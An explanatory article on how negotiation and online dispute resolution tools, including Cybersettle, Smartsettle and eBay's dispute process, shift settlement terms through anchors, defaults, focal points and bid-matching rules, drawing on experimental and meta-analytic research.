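# How AI negotiation aids steer what people agree to

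## How negotiation aids work and how an agreement can be steered

A negotiation aid is software that gives advice on, structures or carries out part of a negotiation, for one side or both. People encounter it when they settle an insurance claim, complain about an online purchase, prepare for a salary talk or sell something second-hand. The commercial sites of the late 1990s compared the two sides' secret bids and announced whether they met. By 2026, language models were advising negotiators in ordinary prose, and AI agents were making and accepting offers for their users. Using such software to settle disputes, with or without a human mediator, is called online dispute resolution (ODR).

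Any of these aids can steer an agreement. An aid steers an agreement when it changes what people agree to, whether the change is good or bad for them. For example, advice steers a deal whether it stops a buyer from overpaying or leads the buyer to overpay.

### Kinds of aid

Some aids serve one party, such as a chatbot that helps a job candidate decide what salary to ask for. The candidate's gain may come at the employer's expense. Others serve both parties, much as a mediator does. A third group serves the platform where the parties meet. A marketplace loses money on every prolonged dispute, so it may care more about closing cases quickly than about who gets what. These groups overlap in practice, because a marketplace's tool can look neutral to buyer and seller while the marketplace writes its rules.

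Aids also differ in what they do, and therefore in how much they leave to the people involved.

| What the aid does | What the parties still decide | What can move the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Compares secret bids | How much to bid | The rule that turns two bids into one price |
| Offers a menu | Which option to pick | The options on the list and the one already ticked |
| Suggests a figure | Whether to follow it | The figure itself |
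| Acts alone | The instructions given beforehand | Every offer and acceptance |

Economists have studied aids that compare the two sides' proposals in the laboratory, under the name "automated negotiation". *An Experimental Investigation of Online Dispute Resolution* describes this as a procedure in which an algorithm, rather than a human third party, receives and evaluates both sides' proposals. A delegate, by contrast, is an AI agent that makes or accepts offers without asking its user each time. Someone who reads a suggested figure can reject it, but a delegate's user may not get the chance.

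### What there is to move

Suppose a seller will take at least $60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $100. These are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before walking away. The prices in between are the bargaining range, where both prefer a deal to no deal. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. The total gain, called the surplus, is $40 at any price in the range, so the price only determines how they split it.

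An aid can therefore move the price by up to $40 without making either of them regret the deal. A small change in price can greatly change how the surplus is divided. Moving the price from $80 to $88 raises it by only 10 percent but increases the seller's share of the surplus from 50 to 70 percent. Neither person is likely to notice. The seller, for example, does not know that the buyer would have paid $100, so a sale at $65 seems reasonable.

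An aid can also prevent a deal. If it persuades the seller to hold out for $105, there is no sale and the $40 surplus is lost. When the parties are negotiating over more than price, the size of the surplus can depend on the terms they choose. For example, a buyer who badly wants early delivery and a seller who badly wants cash can each give way on what matters less to them, and an aid that finds this trade leaves both better off.

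### Anchors

An anchor is a number seen early that pulls later offers and judgments towards it. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, which did not involve bargaining. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The average guess was 25 percent among people who had seen the 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen the 65.

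Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. On one account, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop at the first value that seems plausible. On another, the anchor changes what comes to mind. Someone who considers whether a townhouse is worth $750,000 thinks of the garden and the oak floors, and those thoughts then influence the estimate. On a third, people take the number as a hint because they assume nobody would mention it without a reason. Orr and Guthrie doubt that the third account explains much in negotiation, where the number usually comes from an opponent whom the negotiator has good reason to distrust. But the user of a negotiation aid probably does take its number as a hint, because the aid is not an opponent.

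The opening offer is the most studied anchor in bargaining. In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments in which buyers and sellers negotiated a price, and whichever side made the first offer got the better outcome. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information inconsistent with that offer, an easy defence that an aid could prompt.

The largest collection of this evidence is a meta-analysis by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, which pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who moved first did better than people who moved second by 0.42 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The business school IMD reports in *The start of the deal* that first movers come out ahead in roughly 60 percent of negotiations.

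The advantage of making the first offer may not be real. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and when Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for this, three methods put the first-mover effect at −0.13, −0.03 and 0.10, none distinguishable from zero, while a fourth left it at 0.32. There is stronger evidence that the size of the opening offer matters. Opening offers correlated with final terms at 0.62, and the link weakened but survived every correction. The correlation could arise because people in a strong bargaining position open high, but experiments that assigned the opening figure also found that ambitious openings beat moderate ones by 1.14, with corrected estimates ranging from 0.32 to the original 1.14.

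Two new experiments in the same work show the pull of an opening offer more directly. In the first, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant with a ceiling of $25 million, and a scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. The opening price accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in first counteroffers and 32 percent in final ones. The 13 percent figure is the better measure of anchoring, because the seller refused every offer below its opening price, which gave buyers another reason to keep raising their offers. In the second experiment, another 1,069 people negotiated the sale of a café with several issues at stake, and the figures fell to 7 percent for first counteroffers and 18 percent for final ones.

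High openings also produced more impasses (by 0.42 standard deviations) and left the other side less satisfied (by 0.40). Older studies often missed the increase in impasses. In the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School points out that some researchers dropped negotiations that ended without a deal, which makes aggressive openings look more effective than they are. Even Petrowsky and colleagues found only seven studies that reported impasses in usable form. In their own experiments, anger was the strongest explanation for why buyers expected talks to fail. A high figure from software might provoke less anger than the same figure from a seller, but these experiments didn't test that.

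The meta-analysis deliberately left out third-party estimates, such as the figures an aid gives, but broader research on anchoring partly fills this gap. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 effects on judgments of all kinds, reports an average effect of 0.825 that stays large after correction for publication bias. The effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is random or when people have money at stake. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of what people will pay or accept, and noted that later studies found weaker and less consistent effects than early ones. Bargainers have money at stake, which suggests an effect smaller than the 0.825 average, but an aid's figure is not random, or at least does not look it, which suggests a larger one.

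### Defaults

A default is the option that is already selected, or that takes effect if the user does nothing. When one person chooses alone, a default can influence the choice because keeping it takes no effort, because somebody seems to recommend it, or because the person feels the option is already theirs. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though several studies found no effect and two found the reverse.

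That average probably overstates the effect of defaults. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a wider collection of experiments on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, including defaults. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. The result concerns nudges in general and the experiments varied widely, so it does not show that defaults fail. But nobody should assume, without checking, that a default on a settlement screen would have an effect of 0.68.

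A negotiation has a second sort of default, which is whatever happens if the parties fail to agree, and it can work without inertia. In *Conciliation, Social Preferences, and Pre-Trial Settlement*, Belarouci, Lenglin and Suchon (2025) gave pairs of people 60 seconds to divide a loss of €10 between them. If a pair failed to agree, a program imposed a split it had drawn at random and charged each player a further euro. Before each round, each player had an even chance of learning what that split would be. Among pairs who settled and had at least one informed player, the agreed split was on average 64 cents from equal when the program's split was within a euro of equal. When the program's split was four to five euros from equal, the average was €1.92.

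Someone who knows that failure will cost them €2 has little reason to accept a €5 share of the cost, so the fallback sets their reservation value. A platform can therefore change settlements without proposing any terms. If its rules refund the buyer whenever talks break down, sellers will rationally settle for less.

### Focal points

A focal point is an outcome that stands out, such as the midpoint between two offers or a round number. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that such outcomes matter because bargainers have to guess each other's expectations. Within the bargaining range, both sides prefer a deal to none, but each would like the other to give way. If one outcome is conspicuous, each side can expect the other to expect it, and holding out for more starts to look pointless. This can happen even if the outcome is unfair and both sides correctly judge what everything is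 worth.

*Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this holds when people can bargain freely. Two players saw a grid on their screens with a coloured base for each of them and several discs worth a few pounds each. They had 90 seconds to claim discs and agree on who got which. A disc's position did not affect its value or who could claim it. But a disc close to a player's base looks like it belongs to that player, and the question was whether this would affect how they divided the discs.

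With two £5 discs, almost every pair took one each, whether the discs sat near the bases or midway between them. With a £6 disc and a £5 disc, one player had to take less. When the £6 disc lay nearer to one player, that player got it in 58 percent of pairs in one round of sessions and 69 percent in another. The other player got it in 39 and 27 percent, and the remaining pairs mostly failed to agree. The disc's position therefore often settled who got the extra pound, even though it had no bearing on the payoffs.

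The effect had limits. With discs worth £8 and £3, the nearer player's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, and about a quarter of the pairs got nothing. In another game, the layout pointed to a division of £8 against £3 although £6 against £5 was possible, and none of the 72 pairs followed it. Nor did the layout lead people to give up money for the sake of equality. In the ten cases where the cue favoured one of two equally good unequal divisions, the favoured player did significantly better in four, one of them only at the loosest significance threshold. Isoni and colleagues call the tendency relatively weak. Players mostly looked for the least unequal way to share all the money, and used the cue to choose between equally good divisions.

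Real price negotiations contain many more ties. The players in this experiment could see every payoff, so they knew what an equal split was. The buyer and seller of the bicycle cannot work out that an equal split is $80, because neither knows the other's limit. They can see the midpoint between their offers, but that depends on where they opened. If the buyer starts at $50 and the seller at $110, the midpoint is $80. If the seller starts at $130 instead, the midpoint is $90, and "splitting the difference" gives the seller three quarters of the surplus. An aid that proposes the midpoint may look neutral and still let one side's opening offer shift the price in that side's favor.

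### What a neutral suggestion does

A suggested offer, a specific figure or term that an aid proposes to a party, may work as both an anchor and a focal point. The experiment by Belarouci and colleagues is a good baseline for judging what software adds, because the suggestions came from a human with no stake in the result. In half of their conditions, this third participant, the conciliator, watched the pair bargain over the €10 loss and could suggest splits. The conciliator always knew which split the program would impose if the pair failed to agree. The suggestions were not binding, and the players could not accept one directly; one of them had to propose it as their own.

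On average, conciliation did not change how often pairs failed to agree or how they divided the loss, but it helped them settle in less time and with fewer offers. In a separate task, players divided money between themselves and an anonymous recipient. Pairs in which both players chose selfishly in that task were the one exception to the average result on how the loss was divided, reaching more equal agreements when a conciliator was present.

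With a random fallback drawn evenly from all possible splits, conciliation shifted agreements an estimated 12 cents towards equality, with a standard error of 11 cents. This null result leaves room for a true shift of about 30 cents on a €10 loss, but hardly for one of a euro. A larger difficulty in applying the result to software is that the conciliators chose what to suggest. Their opening suggestions typically lay between an equal split and the one the program would impose, which is roughly where bargainers were heading anyway. The experiment therefore can't show how the average agreement would have changed if all the conciliators had leaned one way.

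For that, someone has to vary the suggestion at random, as Dickinson and Hunnicutt, in *Nonbinding Recommendations*, did. They had 77 pairs bargain for 20 rounds over a number that divided $2 between them, with an even division at 500. In some conditions a computer announced a suggestion halfway through the three minutes, drawn from a bell curve centred on 500 with a spread of about 60. Higher suggestions led to higher settlements. By their estimates, a suggestion of 560 instead of 440 raised the agreed number by about 22 points, a little under a fifth of the difference, or some 11 cents of the $2. (Dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the suggestion gives the anchoring index, a measure that comes up again in connection with undue influence.)

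Part of that pull was rational. In several conditions, an arbitrator would impose an outcome if talks failed and would give weight to the suggestion, so both sides could use it to predict what they would get without a deal. Dickinson and Hunnicutt build on a model in which people settle partly to avoid the risk of arbitration, and the amount each would give up to avoid it grows with the variance of the award. In the bicycle example, suppose both sides expect an award of $80, give or take $10, and each would give up $4 to avoid the risk. The seller will then take $76 and the buyer will pay $84, which leaves a range of $8. If a neutral party then suggests $90 and the arbitrator gives that suggestion half the weight, the expected award rises to $85. The uncertainty halves, so the variance falls to a quarter and each side will now give up only $1. The range is now $84 to $86, only $2 wide.

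By this reasoning, a good forecast could make agreement harder because it removes the fear that leads people to settle. But in the experiment, the opposite effect was stronger when the arbitrator ignored the suggestion. In that case, a suggestion cut the chance of a dispute by about nine percentage points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When the arbitrator gave the suggestion half the weight, the advantage disappeared.

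The two experiments are more compatible than their headline findings suggest. A neutral adviser doesn't change the average settlement when it suggests terms people would have reached anyway, but changing its suggestion does. Comparing outcomes with and without an aid can therefore show no effect on the terms, even though a different suggested figure would have changed them. A platform could also value the aid only for its speed and later change the figure for its own reasons.

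### Steering and undue influence

Almost any aid worth using changes what people agree to, so steering by itself is no ground for complaint. Undue influence is influence that makes an agreement no longer properly the party's own. (The law has narrower tests.)

The size of a price shift does not show whether an aid influenced the seller fairly. Suppose an aid shows a bicycle's seller that similar ones recently sold for about $95, and the price rises from $75 to $92. This shifts $17 of a $40 surplus to the seller, who can check the evidence and ignore it. Now suppose the buyer has paid for the aid, but the seller thinks it is neutral. The aid fills in an asking price of $72, and the seller leaves it unchanged. This shifts only $3 to the buyer, but the seller has a much stronger grievance, because the aid hid who had paid for it and the seller needed to know that to judge whether to trust its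 number.

Asking whether anyone regrets the deal doesn't help either, because both sides would prefer any price between $60 and $100 to no sale. The second seller would still rather sell the bicycle for $72 than keep it, but would have reason to object on learning who had paid for the suggestion.

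## Blind bidding at Cybersettle and Smartsettle

In blind bidding, software compares secret bids and announces a settlement only if they meet a preset rule. It suits disputes over a single sum, such as what an insurer should pay for an injury, where both sides accept that some payment is due but neither wants to name a realistic figure first. The choice of rule for turning two bids into one sum can change the amount, both directly and by changing how people bid, even though the software doesn't estimate what the claim is worth.

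### Cybersettle's procedure

Cybersettle grew out of a deadlocked insurance claim in 1995. Charles Brofman, then a trial lawyer, was trying to settle the claim. The demand had reached $1 million, although by his account both sides knew it was worth far less. Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration* describes how each lawyer wrote down his real limit and handed it to a court clerk. The clerk was to give a thumbs-up if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other and otherwise destroy the papers. The figures were within $1,000, and the lawyers split the difference. By 1998 Brofman and his partner James Burchetta had decided to do the same thing on the web.

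Pinsent Masons, a law firm that covered the site in its news service, describes four steps:

1. The insurer's claims handler enters three offers, one per round. Each is the most the insurer will pay in that round.
2. The claimant's lawyer, on hearing of the case, enters three demands. Each is the least the client will take in that round.
3. The software compares the first offer with the first demand, then the second pair, then the third.
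4. If the offer in any round is higher than the demand, the case settles at the midpoint between them.

Suppose the insurer enters offers of $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and the claimant's lawyer enters demands of $110,000, $90,000 and $70,000. The first two rounds fail. In the third, the offer exceeds the demand by $10,000, and the case settles at $75,000.

If three rounds of bidding fail, the parties can resubmit the case. Lawyers in a product liability case did so twice the day after their first set of bids failed, and settled for $12.5 million on the third attempt, less than 24 hours after they began. The company thought this might be the largest settlement ever reached through a web application. A bidder who expects further attempts has a reason not to make their best offer in the first.

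### Variants in the patent

The patent that Cybersettle's founders applied for in 1999 contains a different price rule. In *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* (Burchetta and Brofman, 2005), a case settles at the demand if the offer meets or exceeds it. The case settles at the midpoint only if the offer falls slightly short, for example if it is at least 70 percent of the demand or within $5,000 of it. Inventors can patent methods they don't use, so the patent shows what the founders considered but doesn't prove what the site ran.

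The choice between these rules matters most to a claimant who undervalues the claim. If an injured person without a lawyer demands $20,000 when the insurer has offered $80,000, that person gets $50,000 under the midpoint rule and $20,000 under the patent's rule. Burchetta and Brofman list as one benefit to a defendant who starts the process that a plaintiff who doesn't know what the claim is worth may settle for much less than the defendant would have to pay elsewhere.

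The tolerance band can make an insurer pay more than it offered. If the insurer offers $70,000 and the claimant demands $100,000, the offer is 70 percent of the demand, just enough to settle the case at the midpoint of $85,000. The patent includes a calculator that shows the insurer this maximum before it commits, so an insurer unwilling to pay more than $85,000 learns to offer $70,000.

Other options in the patent change the price more openly. Whoever first brings a dispute to the site can receive a "windfall", a better price than the normal formula gives. A side can also buy an extra "power round" after the ordinary rounds fail. In one example, an offer of $50,000 and a demand of $55,000 would normally settle at $52,500, but a claimant who bought the round would receive $51,250.

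The most direct form of steering in the patent is the "facilitator", a program or person who sends the parties encouraging messages without revealing the other side's bid. In one example, a claimant thinks an injury merits $200,000. Before making any demand, the claimant reads that similar local claims have settled for between $38,000 and $55,000. In another example, the last offer was $100,000 and the last demand was $118,000, and the two had to come within $12,000 of each other to settle. After a message about similar settlements, the claimant lowers the demand to $110,000. The claim settles at the midpoint, $105,000, less $3,000 that the claimant had agreed to give up for the power round.

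Accurate information of this kind can help a claimant who doesn't know the going rate. But the past settlements could come from the same system, so if early claimants settled for low amounts, the messages would steer later claimants toward low settlements too. Burchetta and Brofman also wanted the messages to have a "positive or encouraging bias". Their samples include a message that the insurer will raise its offer if the claimant lowers the demand, but software that has only the bids can't determine whether this is true.

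### New York City's claims

New York City, which pays claims against it out of its own funds, was the first government body to adopt Cybersettle. About 24,000 people a year filed claims against the city. When the city announced the trial in February 2004, Claims Journal reported that about 9,000 of these claims would be eligible, including injuries on pavements, in schools and on the roads. The city would enter each claim and its own offers, and Cybersettle would then invite the claimant's lawyer to respond.

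In roughly the first 90 days, the city reached 200 settlements averaging a little over $11,000. Michael Aaronson, who ran the comptroller's claims bureau, told Government Technology that the same types of claim averaged about $27,500 if they went to litigation, a difference of about $16,000 per claim. At the launch, the company reported 83,000 transactions worth more than half a billion dollars. It later reported more than 90,000 worth $600 million, with about 60 percent of cases settling within 60 days. It gave no settlement rate for similar cases handled by phone or letter, so the 60 percent doesn't show how many deals the software added.

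Aaronson's $16,000 figure probably overstates the saving, because claims that reach litigation are likely to involve worse injuries than those that settle within three months. People with worse injuries have more reason to hold out. If the two groups were alike, the claimants who used Cybersettle accepted $16,000 less than they could have had, in return for quicker money and lower legal costs. The city's technology chief expected the system to reduce the city's payouts, mainly by avoiding litigation. These figures can't show how much of the reduction came from claimants accepting less.

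### How the midpoint rule shapes bids

If both sides entered their true limits, called reservation values, the midpoint rule would settle every case that could settle and divide the surplus equally. But each side can get a better price by bid shading, which means bidding less generously than its reservation value. Too much shading loses the deal. In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how much shading is best for each side when the other is also shading.

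Their model has one round of bidding. Each side knows its own limit but only the odds of the other's, the two limits are independent, and both sides care only about their average gain in money. In the simplest version, every limit between 0 and 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) is equally likely for either side. Write v for the payer's limit and c for the claimant's. Each of the following bids is then the best reply to the other:

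- The payer bids 2/3 v + 8.33.
- The claimant asks 2/3 c + 25.

The payer's formula comes from weighing two effects of raising its bid, b, by one unit. The price goes up by half a unit in every case that would have settled anyway. On the other hand, a few more cases settle, and each of these is worth v − b to the payer. Claimants who follow their formula never ask less than 25, and their demands spread evenly above that, so the number of cases that would have settled anyway is proportional to b − 25. The two effects balance when v − b = (b − 25)/2, which rearranges to the payer's formula. The same reasoning gives the claimant's. (Payers with limits below 25 and claimants with limits above 75 can't settle with anyone who bids this way, whatever they do.)

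Suppose a payer would pay up to 80 and a claimant would accept as little as 50. The payer bids 61.67, the claimant asks for 58.33, and they settle at 60. The midpoint of their actual limits is 65. The payer gains 20 and the claimant gains 10.

Under these formulas the settlement always lies a third of the way from the true midpoint back towards 50. With limits of 50 and 20, for example, the true midpoint is 35 and the case settles at 40. This favours payers on claims that are large for their type and claimants on small ones. The shift comes from the two sides' shared belief about the range in which limits usually fall, even though nobody has suggested a figure to either of them.

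If the payer's limit falls to 70 and the claimant's stays at 50, the payer bids 55 and the claimant still asks 58.33, so they don't settle, although any price between 50 and 70 would have suited both. In general, cases settle only if the payer's limit is at least 25 above the claimant's. Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2023), in *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*, show that with the same range of values, half of all pairs have a possible deal, but only 28 percent of all pairs have a large enough gap to settle. The other 22 percent fail to reach a deal. These lost deals are the least valuable, and account for about 16 percent of the possible gains.

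Better design can't eliminate this loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between two people with private limits unless an outsider pays a subsidy (Parco and Murphy, 2012, *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*). The model also has infinitely many other equilibria. The one above stands out because its formulas are linear and it gives the two sides the largest expected gain. Real cases also depart from the model's assumptions. Cybersettle's clients had several rounds, and both sides in a lawsuit care about what a court would award, so their limits aren't independent. The model is therefore more reliable for predicting which way people shade their bids than by how much.

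Even so, it shows that inexperienced claimants need advice. If a claimant with a limit of 50 bids 50, and the payer has a limit of 80 and shades its bid as the formula recommends, they settle at 55.83 and the claimant gets less than a fifth of the surplus. Bidding well takes a sense of what the other side is likely to accept, which an insurer has from thousands of earlier cases but a person with one injury doesn't. Burchetta and Brofman promoted their system as one that didn't require claimants to be capable negotiators, but a lawyer at Masons thought that even in standard cases clients would need advice on tactics such as where to start the bidding.

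### Why a tolerance band doesn't help much

Letting a case settle when the bids nearly meet sounds like a cheap way to rescue deals. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, tested this with the patent's price rule and a band of 30 percent, which they found to be the usual figure among providers. (They measured the band from the offer, while the patent measures it from the demand.)

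Without the band, the price is whatever the claimant demanded. The payer's bid affects only whether the case settles, so its best bid is its true limit. With the band, a bid slightly below the demand still settles the case at the midpoint, so a lower bid then means a lower price. By their formulas, the payer's best bid falls to 79 percent of its limit, while the claimant's demand hardly changes. The payer lowers its bid by nearly as much as the band allows, so the band adds few settlements. For limits spread evenly between 0 and 100, about 27 percent of all pairs settle with the band and 25 percent without it.

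In their laboratory experiment, people bargained for 40 rounds with or without the band. Some had limits that usually overlapped (40 to 100 for the payer, 0 to 60 for the claimant), and others had wider ranges that made a deal less certain. With the band, people bid more aggressively and didn't reach more agreements. Payers made offers closer to their limits when the risk of disagreement was greater. The published version, *Does resorting to online dispute resolution promote agreements?* (Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand, 2008), reaches the same conclusion. It compares two kinds of sealed bidding, so it doesn't show that people would do better by talking.

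### Secret bids alongside ordinary bargaining

Before the commercial sites existed, the law professor Geoffrey Miller and the economist Robert Gertner proposed a similar device for the courts in *Settlement Escrows* (1994). A neutral agent, perhaps the court clerk, receives offers from both sides of a lawsuit. If the offers cross, the case settles at the midpoint. If they don't, the agent tells nobody what the offers were, or even that anyone made one. The parties can still negotiate in the usual way before and afterwards.

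They argue that a reasonable offer can reveal a weak case. A plaintiff who knows that the injury was minor would gladly settle early for a modest sum. But a defendant who hears that demand will conclude that the case is weak and counter with a lower figure. So the plaintiff waits, and both sides spend money on lawyers. In an escrow, the defendant learns of the plaintiff's low demand only after the case has settled, when it is too late to respond with a lower offer.

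Some information still leaks. If a defendant submits an offer that should satisfy any plaintiff with a weak case and then hears nothing, the defendant can conclude that this plaintiff has a strong case. A plaintiff with a weak case may therefore stay out of the escrow, hoping to make it look strong. Gertner and Miller accept this and claim only that secrecy reduces the problem. A defendant whose offer was too low to satisfy any plaintiff learns nothing from the silence.

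Babcock and Landeo (2004), in *Settlement escrows*, tested the idea in an experiment where one side knew more than the other about the damage. Pairs settled significantly more often with an escrow than without one. This doesn't contradict the poor results for tolerance bands, because Babcock and Landeo added secret bids to ordinary bargaining, while Gabuthy and Marchand changed the rule for bids that were already secret.

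Babcock and Landeo also measured the quality of each outcome as a percentage of the true damage. If the plaintiff's loss is $10,000 and the case settles for $7,000, the figure is 70 percent. The escrow raised this percentage, meaning that the injured side recovered more of its loss, which a settlement rate can't show. Real sites would struggle to copy the measure, since only an experimenter knows the true damage. New York's figures don't show how much of their losses claimants recover, so a fall in average payments, which the city counts as an improvement, could mean that claimants are recovering less.

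### Shading when honesty pays

People may shade their bids because they have worked out that it earns them more, or because they think that is how one bargains. To tell these apart, Parco and Murphy used a game in which shading gained nothing. A bonus for reaching agreement changed the payoffs so that a seller earned the buyer's bid minus the seller's own value, and a buyer earned the buyer's own value minus the seller's ask. A player's own bid decided only whether there was a deal, so shading could lose the deal but never improve its terms.

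Forty students each played 50 rounds against changing partners, with instructions that spelled this out. Sellers, whose true values ran from 0 to 100, still asked for at least about five points more than their value around 40 percent of the time. They gave their exact value 22 percent of the time. Buyers bid below their true value 45 percent of the time, but some of these low bids did them no harm, because a buyer with a value above 100 could safely bid 100. Pairs reached about 89 percent of the possible deals, while honest bidding would have reached them all.

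Explanation and practice both helped. An earlier experiment used the same payoffs but described the bonus separately, and its players made deals in 60 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent in this one. Sellers also bid more truthfully in the second half of the session. Someone with a single insurance claim gets no practice rounds, and no real site pays users a bonus on this scale, so shading is probably heavier on commercial sites. Shading also occurs in markets with many traders. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, found that bargaining with hidden bids doubled efficiency compared with no bargaining, but that some players lost deals by pushing for a larger share.

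If people shade their bids predictably, software could try to correct for it. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment on this in June 2026, with 3,200 planned participants. Cybersettle and Smartsettle were among the systems that prompted it. Two people each request a share of 100 points, and each has a private fallback if they fail to agree. In one version, when the requests add up to more than 100, the software predicts each person's fallback from their request and uses the predictions to propose a split. If people typically ask for 10 points more than their fallback, the software would treat incompatible requests of 55 and 50 as fallbacks of 45 and 40, and propose 52.5 and 47.5. Either person can refuse the proposal.

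In July, Hakimov noted that requests under this version did not differ significantly from those under plain sealed bidding, and added a version with a correction 50% larger. The finding gives no clear sign that people ask for even more once software discounts their requests, but participants played only four rounds for small sums. Insurers would have far more time and reason to learn how the correction works.

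### Smartsettle ONE

Smartsettle ONE, made by iCan Systems of British Columbia, mixes open and secret bids. *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE* (Thiessen and Holt, 2017), written by the company's president and its head of product development, explains the system through an invented disability claim, based on a real one, over benefits worth about $97,000. The two sides first agree on a draft settlement with the amount left blank and on a range for that amount, here $0 to $100,000. The range then appears on the screen as a slider.

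Each side then places two flags on the slider. The green flag marks a visible bid, and the yellow flag marks a secret figure that the side would accept. In the first session, the claimant puts the green flag at $80,000 and the yellow one at $55,000. The insurer's visible bid is $25,000 and its secret one is $40,000. The secret bids don't overlap, so the software reports only that there is no agreement. The claimant then declares the next session final and secretly drops to $48,000. The insurer goes up to $54,000.

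The midpoint of those final bids is $51,000, but the case settles at $52,000, because Smartsettle favours the side that made the smaller last move. The formula is:

Settlement = (Tc × Ac + Ti × Ai) / (Tc + Ti)

Here Ac and Ai are the final secret bids of the claimant and the insurer, and Tc and Ti are the distances each moved in the last session. The claimant moved $7,000 and the insurer $14,000, so the insurer's bid counts twice as much, and the price is two thirds of the way from the claimant's bid to the insurer's. If the insurer had bid $50,000 at the start instead of $40,000, its last move would have been $4,000 and it would have paid about $50,200.

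Thiessen and Holt present this formula as a way to stop people from holding back when they expect an even split. It rewards a realistic first bid but does much less to discourage holding back in the last session. If the claimant had stopped at $49,000 instead of $48,000, the settlement would have been $500 higher, at $52,500, and the midpoint rule would have given the same increase. The formula also treats a small last move as a sign of early effort, although a side can make its last move small by refusing to concede.

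An optional "deal closer" can bridge a small gap between the secret bids. Each side states how much further it would move. If the bids are $45,000 and $55,000 and both sides agree to move $5,000, the case settles at $50,000. As with Cybersettle's band, a bidder who expects this step has a reason to hold back $5,000 from the secret bid.

Smartsettle's best-known case is a 2019 dispute over about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. The claim was filed through the online money claims service of the courts in England and Wales, and it settled within an hour of the parties' first using the tool. Graham Ross, the mediator who introduced them to it through his own dispute resolution website, told the Law Gazette that it was the first such settlement in a public court there. *Online Collaboration Algorithms for Small Claims* (Thiessen and Holt, 2019) repeats his account.

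Ross had an interest in the tool's success, and his account leaves out the figure the parties agreed on. The case had been in the court process for three months, telephone mediation had failed, and a hearing was already scheduled. People often settle as a hearing approaches, even without a slider. The tool plausibly closed this case quickly, but a single success chosen by its promoter can't show how often it works or whom it favours.

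### What moves the price and what secrecy protects

Final bids of $54,000 from the insurer and $48,000 from the claimant would settle at $51,000 under the midpoint rule, at $48,000 under the rule in Cybersettle's patent and at $52,000 in Smartsettle's example. The choice of formula can therefore shift up to $4,000 of the $6,000 overlap from one side to the other, before either side adjusts its bids to suit the formula. Both sides agree to the formula in advance, but they don't know it equally well. In the patent's preferred arrangement, the settlement conditions vary by insurer, and a claimant first sees them when the invitation arrives.

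The slider's range can also affect the price. If it had stopped at $60,000, the claimant could not have opened at $80,000, and a figure such as $48,000 would have looked high instead of average. The range may also enter the formula. When a case settles in the first session, the software has no earlier secret bid to measure each move from. It might measure from the end of the slider or from the green flag, and Thiessen and Holt's example of such a deal doesn't show which, because both give the same result. Nobody seems to have tested how much the range matters by varying it at random, which would be easy to do.

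The companies' insurance customers clearly prefer lower settlements. Thiessen and Holt tell insurers that the approach may let them settle claims for less than in the past. The savings could come from lower costs, which would benefit both sides, or from claimants accepting less than they would have got by bargaining.

Secrecy protects both sides from one kind of influence. A hidden bid can't anchor the other side or become the floor for the next round of talks if the case fails to settle. For that reason, New York's officials had been reluctant to name their top figure before a lawsuit. With blind bidding, Aaronson said, "we can give our best number without fear". The claimant's lawyer can likewise name a low figure.

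Smartsettle only partly protects against anchoring, because its green flags are visible opening offers and can anchor like any others. A facilitator's message about past settlements can also anchor the claimant, and it comes from a source that seems to have no stake in the price.

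## eBay's dispute flow and its menus, defaults and deadlines

Blind bidding requires both sides to name a figure. An eBay buyer with a problem instead picks from a list, and if one side stops replying, a rule determines what happens. The average dispute involves about $100, too little to justify paying a mediator, so software handles most of the process. The list, the deadlines and the no-reply rule all affect what the two sides can agree to.

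### From 200 disputes to 60 million a year

In March 1999 eBay linked to a pilot dispute service run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A human mediator handled the cases by email, and about 200 arrived in two weeks. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR*, Katsh recalls ending the pilot a little early because the work was overwhelming.

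The pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade, whose mediators resolved several million disputes over the ratings that buyers and sellers give each other. As an outsider, SquareTrade couldn't deal with many other kinds of dispute, so in 2003 eBay took the work in-house and hired Colin Rule to run it. Rule (2010) reports in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* that by November 2010 eBay had more than 60 million disputes a year and software resolved 90 percent of them without human help. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) writes that even 1,000 skilled mediators couldn't have kept up. Each would have had more than 60,000 disputes a year.

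Most of these were probably not negotiations over a refund. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) reports tens of millions of "unpaid item" cases a year, in which a winning bidder hasn't paid. The seller in these cases still has the goods and risks losing only eBay's fee, usually 1 or 2 percent of the price. The 90 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well software settles a dispute over a broken laptop.

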